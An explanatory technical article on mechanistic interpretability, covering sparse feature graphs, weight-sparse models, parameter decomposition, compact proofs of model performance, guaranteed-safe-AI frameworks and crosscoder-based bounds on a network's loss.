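loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |∂s_y,i / ∂s_x,j|

MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error, and s_x and s_y are the feature activations of the two SAEs. The derivative measures how much output feature i changes with input feature j when the input SAE's reconstruction passes through the original MLP layer. The penalty therefore discourages edges across the layer. Each SAE keeps only its k strongest features, so with k = 32 at most 1,024 derivatives per token can be nonzero. Without this limit, training would have to handle a billion or more.

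In one layer of Pythia-410M, setting λ to 0.5 made large derivatives much rarer than with ordinary SAEs and raised the language model's loss only slightly. The features were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. In a smaller Pythia model, training the pair took 72 minutes, slightly more than twice the 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little training time.

Farnik and colleagues also tried the method on a model with its weights reset to random values. The derivatives were much less sparse, which suggests that the sparsity in the trained model reflects something it learned. A commenter on Farnik's post about the paper objected that the measure counts derivatives above a fixed threshold, so if training merely scaled down the MLP layer's output, fewer derivatives would count even though the computation was no simpler. Farnik agreed that sparsity is hard to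 measure properly and suggested rescaling by a quantity that depends mainly on the largest derivatives.

Even where the derivative is small, a larger change to the input could have a large effect. The researchers tested this by reducing input features by 1 (their median activation was 2.5) and found that the derivative accurately predicted the size of the change for 97.7% of pairs. This is a good result for finding which edges usually matter, but a proved bound would also have to account for the other 2.3%, or about 24 of the 1,024 active pairs on each token. The penalty also applies only to features active on the training text, and each pair of SAEs covers a single MLP layer.

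A sparsely connected CLT makes the edges exact and extends them across the whole model. Its developer trained one on the six layers of Pythia-70M, together with SAEs on the attention outputs. Leaving out biases, a feature's activation is

a_t = σ(Σ_s M_ts V_ts a_s)

where σ is the activation function, V_ts is the virtual weight from s to t, and M_ts is either 0 or 1. Training learns this mask along with the features and penalises every 1 in it. The mask is the same for all inputs, so two features are either always connected or never connected. Interference weights can disappear completely, while useful negative weights can stay.

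Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. In one pass, they take the original model's activations as input. In the other, sparse pass, each feature takes input only from the earlier features connected to it. The loss encourages good reconstruction in both passes and keeps the sparse pass's computation close to the original model's. The finished replacement still uses the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors, and every feature has unrestricted access to the embeddings.

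Reconstruction improved as features were given more connections, but it levelled off well short of ordinary SAEs and CLTs. Even with every connection active, errors in the early layers corrupted the input to later ones. A large share of the features never fired. Ordinary dictionaries trained the same way also had this problem, so sparse connections were not the only cause, but the sparse pass had more dead features.

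In the run the developer examined most closely, features had a median of about 100 incoming connections. A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169. Many features and connections looked sensible, but the developer doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, and expected an obvious gain only below about 20 connections per feature. Specific features again add to the number of connections, because a later feature that uses information about animals in general may need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard" and "cat".

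With 100 connections per feature, computing an upper bound on a forbidden token's logit would require summing far fewer terms than in an ordinary CLT. But the bound would apply to a replacement that matches the model less closely.

### A graph from weights alone

Board games are an easier test because their rules define what a correct computation has to achieve. OthelloGPT-small, a three-layer model with 600,000 parameters, predicts legal moves on a six-by-six Othello board with 99.3% accuracy. Its creator trained SAEs on the attention layers and transcoders on the MLP and normalisation layers, then drew a graph without recording activations on any particular game. For MLP features, each edge's strength is the virtual weight, calculated after scaling both features' vectors to length 1.

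The researcher traced the graph backwards from the move A1, keeping only the strongest one or two edges of each kind at every step. In Othello, a player may move to an empty square if a line of the opponent's pieces separates it from one of the player's own. The strongest path ended in features for this situation, with A1 empty, the opponent on A2 and the player on A3. Another feature represented the same pattern on A1, B1 and C1, and a later feature combined the patterns into "A1 is legal".

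Another feature was active when A1 was legal but lowered A1's logit, except on the last move of the game. The researcher guessed that the feature evens out the probabilities when many moves are legal. A graph for all inputs needs negative links like this one.

The edges came from weights alone, but the labels came from average board positions on a sample of games. The researcher did not test the paths by changing activations. Keeping only the top few edges also leaves out any large effect that many small edges produce together, and the graph omits what determines where attention heads attend. The graph shows that weights can be used to find plausible circuits in a very small model, but not that the circuits are complete.

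### Changing the model or splitting its weights

Another way to get few edges is to train the language model itself with few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this for models of Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges, and its main components have only 41 edges to the whole network.

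In another task, the model has to close a nested list with two brackets. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail. The complete model did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had used a readable graph to predict behaviour on a new kind of input, which is rarely possible with a graph of one prompt.

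But these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two. When they altered a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, a map carried the change over to the ordinary model, whose prediction shifted as expected. They call these results preliminary.

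A model with few weights can still have many that are hard to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and had a language model write a rule for when each one matters. They tested the rules on ten new samples of text. The rules worked for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in that model's dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Even in Gao and colleagues' model, most weights had no short rule that worked across the training data, and knowing when a weight matters isn't enough to know what it does.

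Parameter decomposition splits up the original model's weights instead. In the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, each matrix W is a sum of pieces and a remainder Δ:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. The 24 decomposed matrices contain about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 of them matter at any token position. Keeping only the pieces judged important raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model reached losses in that range after 8–12% of its training, so the drop in performance is substantial.

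The method aims directly at explanations that can be combined. If a set of pieces S₁ explains the output on text x₁, and S₂ explains it on x₂, then all these pieces together should still explain both:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

Repeating this step would gradually build an account of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their pieces are robust enough for that, and they have not yet described how the pieces interact inside the MLP layers' nonlinear functions.

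In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each piece to a feature in the activations, so that the piece is active exactly when the feature is. They train the pieces to reproduce the output of one matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues train on the model's final output. This worked better in larger models. In a test on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a separate language model was shown four examples for one piece and one for another, and it picked out the odd one 62% of the time. With pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it did so 20% of the time, which is chance. But Cao and colleagues score an edge by multiplying how well two pieces line up by how active they are together on a sample of text, so the edges depend on the data in much the same way as Anthropic's adjusted weights.

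### How long a full description would be

All these methods look for a description short enough to use, but people disagree about whether one exists. In a comment on Lee Sharkey's Sparsify post, one critic argued that a full explanation of a network should be about as large as the network itself. For a 10-terabyte model, the explanation would be as long as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might shorten it by a factor of 100, which still leaves 100,000 copies. Another critic asked why SAEs should shorten the description at all, since they add features and raise the loss. Anyone willing to accept a higher loss could train a smaller network instead.

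Actual dictionaries support the critics, at least if we count every weight, since Goodfire's CLT is far larger than GPT-2 small itself.

Sharkey replied that we need to describe the network together with a dataset. Because of superposition, the same weights can do different computations depending on which features are present in the text. A record of everything the network does on every text would be far larger than the network, so a description could be longer than the network and still be much shorter than that record. A new text adds little to the description if it only combines circuits that researchers have already described. Training a smaller network with the same performance wouldn't help, because it would have to pack the same computations into fewer weights.

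A critic answered that training data is larger than the network by only a constant factor, perhaps 20 tokens per parameter. Sharkey thought the two sizes should be multiplied, since every piece of text interacts with the weights. They had no agreed way to measure the length of a description, though one commenter suggested using the length of a formal proof. Bushnaq and colleagues still see this as an open problem. Their method favours short descriptions of the weights used on each input, which is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation.

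Sharkey accepted that a complete manual might well be as large as the critic said, and expected AI systems to write most of it. He also argued that many uses don't need a complete one. An audit for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, just enough to recognise when the relevant circuits are active.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, we have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. Sharkey's partial audit could do this only if we can limit the effect of the rest of the network without describing it in detail.

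## What a guarantee about a network requires

A guarantee about a network has four parts: a property, a set of inputs or a probability distribution over them, a bound, and a proof that the bound holds for the network's own weights. For a forbidden token in GPT-2 small, the property could be the token's logit, the inputs could be all ten-token prompts, and the bound could be a maximum of 5. The proof would have to show that no ten-token prompt raises the logit above 5.

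A guarantee over a distribution asks for less. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where M is the model, t an input, l its correct label, f a score, and E an average over the distribution. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the model's accuracy. A bound of b = 0.95 still allows the model to fail on 5% of inputs. That may be acceptable in ordinary use, but not if someone is searching for those inputs. A bound of 0 is true of every model and says nothing about this one, so it is vacuous.

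The proof must also apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Gross and colleagues reason about exact real numbers, but computers round their calculations. They expect existing methods to account for the rounding errors but leave that to future work.

### Carrying a proof from the substitute to the original

Let g(x) be the forbidden token's logit in the substitute graph on prompt x, and f(x) its logit in the original model. A ceiling on f needs two facts:

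g(x) ≤ B for every x in the set

f(x) − g(x) ≤ ε for every x in the set

Suppose that, for every prompt x, the substitute's logit is at most B and the original's logit f(x) exceeds it by at most ε. Then f(x) ≤ B + ε. If B is 4 and ε is 1, the original's logit never exceeds 5. Close agreement on sampled text doesn't prove the bound ε, because the gap could be larger on an untested prompt. If the smallest provable ε is 50, the resulting limit of 54 is probably too high to be useful.

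A guarantee of accuracy requires the gap between the substitute and the original to be smaller than the substitute's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. Suppose the substitute gives the right answer a logit of 10 and the best wrong answer 6, a margin of 4. If the original's right logit is at most 1.5 lower and its wrong logits are at most 2 higher, its right logit is at least 8.5 and its wrong logits are at most 8, so it also gives the right answer. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) check this condition for each input. The share of inputs that pass is a lower bound on the original's accuracy.

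Software can sometimes directly prove a limit on how far a substitute's outputs differ from the network's. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) joins an image classifier and one of its circuits into a single network with a shared input. A standard verification program then checks whether any image within a small distance of the chosen ones makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The method can also certify that a circuit stays faithful for any values of the removed parts that some image in the region produces. Circuits found by ordinary sampling failed such checks even under tiny changes to the image. But the guarantee covers only small neighbourhoods of the chosen images, and the circuits are made of the network's own components rather than learned features.

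### Specification, world model and verifier

A ceiling on a logit concerns only what the model outputs, but people usually care about what happens as a result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for guarantees about consequences. It has three components:

- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
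- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The verifier produces a proof or a quantitative bound showing that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

For a self-driving car, the specification could combine traffic rules with a limit on the probability of a collision. The world model would cover the car, other road users and the weather.

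The guarantee can be no better than the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

A feature graph could help mainly with the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Informal testing is at level 1, and they consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. They suggest that splitting a model into parts might allow the reasoning engineers use for redundant components. If two safeguards fail independently, each at most once in 1,000 cases, they fail together at most once in a million. A graph might show whether two safeguards inside one model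 depend on the same features, in which case this calculation would be wrong.

But the framework doesn't always need an account of the network. If an AI system translates a program from C into Rust, the verifier can prove that the new program behaves like the old one, however the system produced it. A feature graph is more useful when nobody can check the outputs in this way.

A substitute graph can't supply the world model, because its nodes describe the network's activity and not the effects of its outputs. It also can't supply a formal definition of harm. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on facts about that person and their circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A formal definition would also have to specify when the advice counts as causing the harm. Developers could use a measurable proxy, but a system that optimises strongly for a proxy may satisfy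 it while still doing harm.

Another option is to forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this requires a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs, which is hard with a black box. Features might help. Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications also includes a level at which learned components stand for human concepts in an otherwise logical statement, and a feature labelled "harmful request" could play that role. But a proof that the model refuses whenever this feature is active would not cover harmful requests that fail to activate it.

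Narrow specifications avoid the problem because they are easy to state. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Another example is a rule that a network never outputs a particular token.

### Compact proofs

Once the property is fixed, the simplest proof is brute force, which means running the model on every input and counting the correct outputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but it is the longest proof and soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. The vacuous lower bound of 0 on accuracy needs no computation. Gross and colleagues look for proofs between these extremes, using knowledge of how a model works to avoid checking every input.

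Each of their proofs consists of a general argument and a computation. The argument shows that the computation returns a valid lower bound for any weights, so a mistaken explanation of the model can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. They then run the computation on a particular model's weights. This run accounts for almost all of the proof's length, so they measure length by the number of arithmetic operations.

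"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests its method on Max-of-K, the task of naming the largest of K numbers. Most of the experiments use four numbers from 0 to 63. The model is a transformer with one attention head, no MLP layer and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. The study includes 102 proof strategies and 151 copies of the model trained from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

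All the copies work in much the same way. From the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each step up in number multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

One strategy, the cubic proof, uses only part of this explanation. In the sequence 5, 60, 12, 33, the largest number is 60, the last is 33, and 5 and 12 are distractions. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, so the distractions do the most harm when they all equal the most damaging number. Changing one number also changes how much attention the others receive, which complicates the argument, but Gross and colleagues prove a version of this claim. They show that if the model is right on every simplified sequence with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the original, such as 60, 5, 5, 33 and 60, 12, 12, 33,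 it is also right on the original.

The computation therefore has to go through combinations of three numbers instead of four. For each combination it assumes the least favourable effect of word order, which barely changes the result because order hardly matters. A sequence counts as correct only if all its simplified versions pass.

The cubic proof shows that average accuracy is at least 95.3% using about 2²⁵ operations, whereas brute force needs 2⁴⁷, roughly four million times as many. The difference grows with sequence length. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes to show that average accuracy is at least 88.4% over the roughly 10³⁶ possible sequences.

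| Proof for sequences of four numbers | Proved accuracy, average of 151 models | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% (exact) | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Subcubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Subcubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with the cheapest limits on the errors | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The subcubic proofs avoid going through combinations of three numbers, so they have to take the worst case of different parts of the model separately, which can make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part contributes k and another −k, where k depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −10, gives −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums. Without that step, the subcubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

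The last two proofs in the table also replace the matrix of attention scores and the direct path from the last token to the output with simpler approximations. These approximations save hardly any operations on such a small model, partly because every proof still multiplies out the matrices that determine what the head copies. Gross and colleagues connect this to not knowing how those matrices implement the copying.

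### Faithfulness and the bound

Some of the subcubic proofs assume that attention depends on a single quantity, the size of the number attended to. This holds more closely in some of the 151 models than in others. Gross and colleagues measured this by comparing the two largest components of the attention matrix, and found that the largest was on average about 620 times the size of the second.

Among proofs of the same type, bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the assumption better. In the type with the clearest trend, the proved share of the true accuracy rises along the fitted line from 54% at a ratio of 500 to 60% at 800. The ratio explains 41% of the variation between models. This is moderate evidence, from a single small task, that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

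Across all the proofs, the relationship reverses, and those that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that these proofs are also shorter, and a shorter description usually discards more of the model. A bound must therefore be judged together with the length of its proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation because they measure both accuracy and simplicity.

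### Small errors that multiply

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. An explanation never fits the weights exactly, and the remaining errors look random. They usually have little effect when the model runs, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

Their example is the matrix of attention scores, which is a product of four matrices: the query-side token embeddings, the query weights, the key weights and the key-side token embeddings. Removing the largest components from each left a product of four matrices that look like noise. The proof depends on the largest difference this product can make between two scores in the same row. The table gives the true value of that difference for one model, along with several upper limits on it.

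| Method | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out, then use the product's largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four matrices these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and their product is about 30. The difference between two entries brings in another factor of √2, which gives 43. The product of the matrices can stretch a vector that much only if each matrix turns its input towards the direction the next one stretches most. Random-looking matrices almost never line up like this, but Gross and colleagues found no way to prove that these don't without multiplying them out. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared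 entries, is quicker to compute but gives an even looser bound.

In the same units, attention scores rise by about 7 from each number to the next. The true error of 1.85 is too small to reverse the order of neighbouring numbers. A limit of 43 equals about six steps, so the proof can't guarantee that the head attends more to 60 than to 55. A limit of 2,732 exceeds the difference in score between 0 and 63. Gross and colleagues found a better method that gives a limit of 5.67, but its fastest version, which needs computation only in proportion to the number of weights, gives 97. Using that version in the attention part of the proof lowers the accuracy bound to about 28%.

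Deeper models are likely to make this worse. If each layer could at worst double an error, the worst-case bound on an error of 0.01 would grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if the actual error stayed near 0.01. In GPT-2 small, the starting errors are already sizable, since cross-layer transcoders leave roughly 20–30% of the variance in its MLP outputs unexplained. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. One alternative they mention is to argue about typical errors instead of the worst case, but that would no longer be a proof.

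### Testing rival explanations of group operations

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare explanations of a network that researchers thought they understood. The network has one hidden layer and learns to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Each input is a pair of the 120 possible reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Two earlier papers disagreed about how the network works. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), it represents reorderings as matrices and multiplies them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up and concluded instead that neurons respond to cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of related reorderings. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices permute a small set of vectors stored in the weights, which explains both observations.

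The proof uses an idealised network that has this structure exactly. Its symmetry guarantees the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to check all 14,400. The proof then applies the margin condition, using an upper limit on the distance between the idealised and original networks for each input.

This method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. For roughly half of the networks, the lower bound was 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks deviated from the proposed structure, for example by leaving out some of the required pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7%.

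A proof based on the coset account gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but the upper limit on their distance from the original networks was larger than those margins. The account doesn't determine the weights closely enough, and the proof has to use the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified.

Earlier interventions on the network had not counted against the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where that account cannot be right, and the results still did not count against it. An explanation can therefore pass this kind of causal test and still be too incomplete to support any bound. Wu and colleagues caution that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence that an explanation is incomplete, because the proof may have used needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

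### Compressing an MLP layer

The Max-of-K models have no MLP layers, which contain most of the nonlinearity in GPT-2 small. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to an MLP layer with 512 neurons, in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier studies had found sparse features at the layer's input and output but not how the layer turns one into the other, so they had to check the layer by running all 3,481 inputs.

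Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. The neurons fall into groups, one for each of four frequencies, and each neuron in a group computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the whole area is proportional to

cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is the frequency. This is largest when c is the right answer.

The proof needs a limit on the difference between the rectangles' area and the true area. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from the point where a neuron evaluates the curve, the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum errors over the neurons gives one limit that holds for every a, b and c, without running the layer on any of them.

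The resulting upper bounds on the relative error are between 0.48 and 0.70 for the four frequencies. The actual errors, found by brute force, are between 0.03 and 0.05, so the bounds are more than ten times too high. Much of the excess arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues could not calculate this cancellation efficiently. They count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, but a naive calculation already gives 0.85. In other networks trained on the same task, where the layer clearly followed this pattern, the median bound was 0.40. These bounds apply to the layer's output, not to the model's accuracy.

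A transcoder graph of GPT-2 small would need a similar limit for each MLP layer, covering every input the layer can receive. Yip and colleagues could calculate theirs because they had worked out by hand a formula that the neurons followed. Nobody has such a formula for GPT-2 small's layers, which is one reason researchers have tried to build compact proofs from crosscoder features instead.

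## Proving a bound from learned features

Every compact proof so far began with people figuring out by hand how one small network works. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, from June 2026, describes a procedure that would replace this step by using a trained crosscoder's features to derive a bound on the network's loss. At present the bound is informative only for a single MLP layer.

A crosscoder describes the activations at many layers with one shared list of feature activations, u. It reconstructs layer l as W_dec^l u, where W_dec^l is that layer's decoder matrix. Anthropic's researchers introduced crosscoders on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, reasoning that neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, so several layers may represent one feature jointly. The shared list also helps with a proof, because separate SAEs would give a new list of features at each layer,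 and we would also have to explain how each list produces the next.

### From the loss to a recursion

The derivation first simplifies the problem by leaving out sequences, embedding and unembedding. Each input x and each correct answer y is then a single vector, and the loss is the distance between y and the network's last activation vector, a^N(x). By the triangle inequality, going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly, so

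‖a^N(x) − y‖ ≤ ‖a^N(x) − W_dec^N u‖ + ‖W_dec^N u − y‖

The second term on the right is the loss the network would have if the crosscoder described its last layer perfectly. We can compute it without running the network. The first term is the crosscoder's error at the last layer, and the rest of the proof puts an upper bound on it.

The proof starts at the input, where it checks that the distance between x and W_dec^0 u is at most some small number ε_0. It then moves up one layer at a time. If f^l is the function that layer l computes, and the error at the previous layer is at most ε_(l−1), then the error at layer l is at most

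ε_l = K_l ε_(l−1) + ‖f^l(W_dec^(l−1) u) − W_dec^l u‖

K_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The first term is therefore the old error after the worst possible stretching. The second term is new error, which the researchers call the feature transition error. We find it by applying the layer to the crosscoder's description of the layer's input and comparing the result with the crosscoder's description of the layer's output.

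The table shows how strongly the bound depends on K, assuming that the description of the input is exact and that every layer adds a new error of 0.1. These values are illustrative and do not come from any model.

| K at every layer | Limit after 1 layer | After 4 layers | After 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.19 | just under 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 409.5 |

If we ignore the final normalisation, a forbidden token's logit can differ from the value the features predict by at most the last error times the length of the token's unembedding vector. For a vector of length 2, this bound is 2.4 when K is 1 and 819 when K is 2, and a bound of 819 logits is too loose to rule anything out.

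Jason Gross, one of the researchers, explained what checking the proof involves to Filan (2025) in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. The proof includes a recorded list u for every input in the dataset. The checker doesn't have to run the encoder that produced u, because a badly chosen u makes the bound looser but not false. The computation used to train the crosscoder doesn't count either, since a compact proof only has to be quick to check. However, the result bounds only the average loss over that dataset. It doesn't apply to prompts without a recorded u, so even a tight bound would not cover every ten-token prompt.

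### Several features at one neuron

Calculating the feature transition error exactly would mean running the layer on every input, which saves nothing over brute force. The proof therefore introduces a function g_v^l(u_v) for each feature v, which depends only on how active that feature is. A second use of the triangle inequality splits the transition error in two:

‖f^l(W_dec^(l−1) u) − W_dec^l u‖ ≤ ‖f^l(W_dec^(l−1) u) − Σ_v g_v^l(u_v)‖ + ‖Σ_v g_v^l(u_v) − W_dec^l u‖

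The first term on the right is the interaction error, the difference between what the layer does to all the features at once and the sum of their separate effects. The second is the single-feature error, the mismatch between those separate effects and the crosscoder's reconstruction. For each feature, we can compute this mismatch in advance at a range of activations and look it up later.

In an MLP layer, the interaction error arises because many features feed the same neuron and the nonlinearity acts on their sum. The researchers attribute each neuron's output to its dominant feature, the one with the largest contribution in absolute value, and treat the rest as error. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so leaving out contributions that add up to 3 changes the neuron's output by at most 3.

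Suppose a neuron receives +6 from feature A, −2 from B and +1 from C, with no bias. Its true output is 5, and the approximation that keeps only A gives 6, an error of 1. Adding the absolute contributions of B and C gives an upper bound of 3 on this error. If the neuron's output weights have length 0.5, the error in the residual stream is at most 1.5.

The interaction metric is one feature's share of that limit:

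I(i, j) = ‖W_out,k‖ · |u_j (W_in W_dec ê_j)_k| / N

Here i is the dominant feature at neuron k, j is another active feature, and ê_j selects feature j's column of the decoder. The quantity between the bars is j's contribution to the neuron's input, and ‖W_out,k‖ is the length of the neuron's output weights. N rescales the result by the typical size of the residual stream to make layers comparable. In the example, B scores 1 and C scores 0.5 before rescaling.

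The metric can be positive even when features don't interact. If B contributed +2 instead of −2, it would still score 1, although the neuron's output would be 9, the sum of what A, B and C produce separately. A low score therefore shows that features other than the dominant one have little effect, but a high score doesn't establish an interaction, because the features' effects may simply add.

Gross expects the work to grow with the square of the number of features, because the proof has to check every pair, and each check takes about as much compute as one run of the network. A crosscoder with 1,536 features, like the main one in the experiments, has about 2.4 million ordered pairs. Its training data contained 2.1 million stories, each many tokens long, so any compute saved on a dataset of that size would be limited. The saving would grow with more data, since the number of pairs stays the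 same.

He told Filan that he doesn't check features one at a time, though it would take less computation, because the proof would then have to treat each feature as if it were the strongest. With 100 active features, it would have to assume that each one faced 99 error terms of the maximum possible size. Checking pairs is enough to determine which feature dominates, and where three features matter at once, a longer proof could check triples.

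The proof is still missing a step even for MLP layers. The function g_v^l is supposed to depend on feature v alone, but in the experiments the dominant feature at a neuron changes from one input to the next. Whether v dominates therefore depends on the other active features. The researchers expect they could extend the proof to allow this, but have not done so.

### Training features to interact less

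The metric is useful even if the proof fails, because a crosscoder can be trained to keep interactions small. The researchers added a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the average contribution of the non-dominant features at each neuron. They call the resulting models computationally sparse crosscoders. An ordinary crosscoder is trained to limit how many features are active on a token, while this kind is also trained to make each neuron respond to only one of those features.

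Most of the experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes short children's stories. The crosscoder read and reconstructed its activations at 17 points, with an average of 20 active features per token. Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30% of a neuron's feature input, measured by adding up absolute contributions. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The share reached 80% at λ = 1,000 and 92% at λ = 2,000, but reconstruction loss was about 20% and 25% higher, respectively.

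To test whether the dominant feature does the work, the researchers removed features at each neuron and measured

fidelity = 1 − (L_ablated − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the original model's loss, L_zero is its loss when the MLP layer's features are all set to zero, and L_ablated is its loss after the removal being tested. A fidelity of 1 means the removal did not change the loss.

In the second layer, with the penalty at λ = 200, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's fidelity, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. The dominant feature can differ at every neuron and token. In the ordinary crosscoder, removing the dominant feature did three times as much damage as removing the second largest, and with the penalty it did eight times as much.

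The stronger penalty looks worse on this measure. With all its features included, the crosscoder trained at λ = 1,000 had only half the fidelity of the ordinary one in the second layer, though its reconstruction loss was just 20% higher. As with transcoders, a small rise in reconstruction error can come with a much larger effect on the model's predictions. The crosscoder that achieves an 80% share therefore describes that layer much less well than its reconstruction loss would lead one to expect.

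The drop in fidelity with depth is a bigger problem. With all features in place, fidelity averaged above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. The crosscoder recovers just 13% of what the last MLP layer contributes, so its error there is large even before any worst-case assumptions in the proof.

The penalty did not make the features harder to interpret. Using descriptions it had written of the features, GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of active examples and 92% of inactive ones for the penalised crosscoder, compared with 90% and 91% for the ordinary one.

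The trade-off between reconstruction and the dominant share was similar in Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It was much worse in a small transformer trained on modular addition, where reconstruction broke down once the share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network uses at least one sine and one cosine component, and both carry information needed to compute the answer. Some computation therefore depends on several features interacting at a neuron, and penalising that interaction makes the description less accurate.

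The list of strongest interactions can reveal problems in a crosscoder. Before the penalty was added, all 20 of the strongest pairs included the same feature, which GPT-4o described as conflict-driven dialogue and plot twists in stories. Afterward, the strongest pairs were more specific, such as features for "loved" and "liked". The researchers also grouped the features of one layer into 73 clusters by interaction strength. Given examples from a cluster, GPT-4o picked the missing member out of five candidates 66% of the time, against 20% by chance. These results, along with a trial of using the metric to spot hidden triggers, suggest that interaction strength measures something meaningful, but they don't tighten the bound.

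### Why the whole-model bound is vacuous

The researchers call the bound for a single MLP layer non-vacuous and cite the dominant feature's share as evidence. That share is an average over measured tokens and neurons, and they do not convert it into a limit on the model's loss. They expect the bound for the whole model to be vacuous. They have shown that a crosscoder could in principle generate a proof, and where its errors would come from.

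Part of the difficulty is K. A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so its simplest Lipschitz bound is 1 plus the constant of the part that computes the result. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that each layer that merely adds a copy of its input doubles the bound. K = 2 is therefore not an extreme choice, while K = 0.5 would require each layer to cancel at least half of any difference already in the stream.

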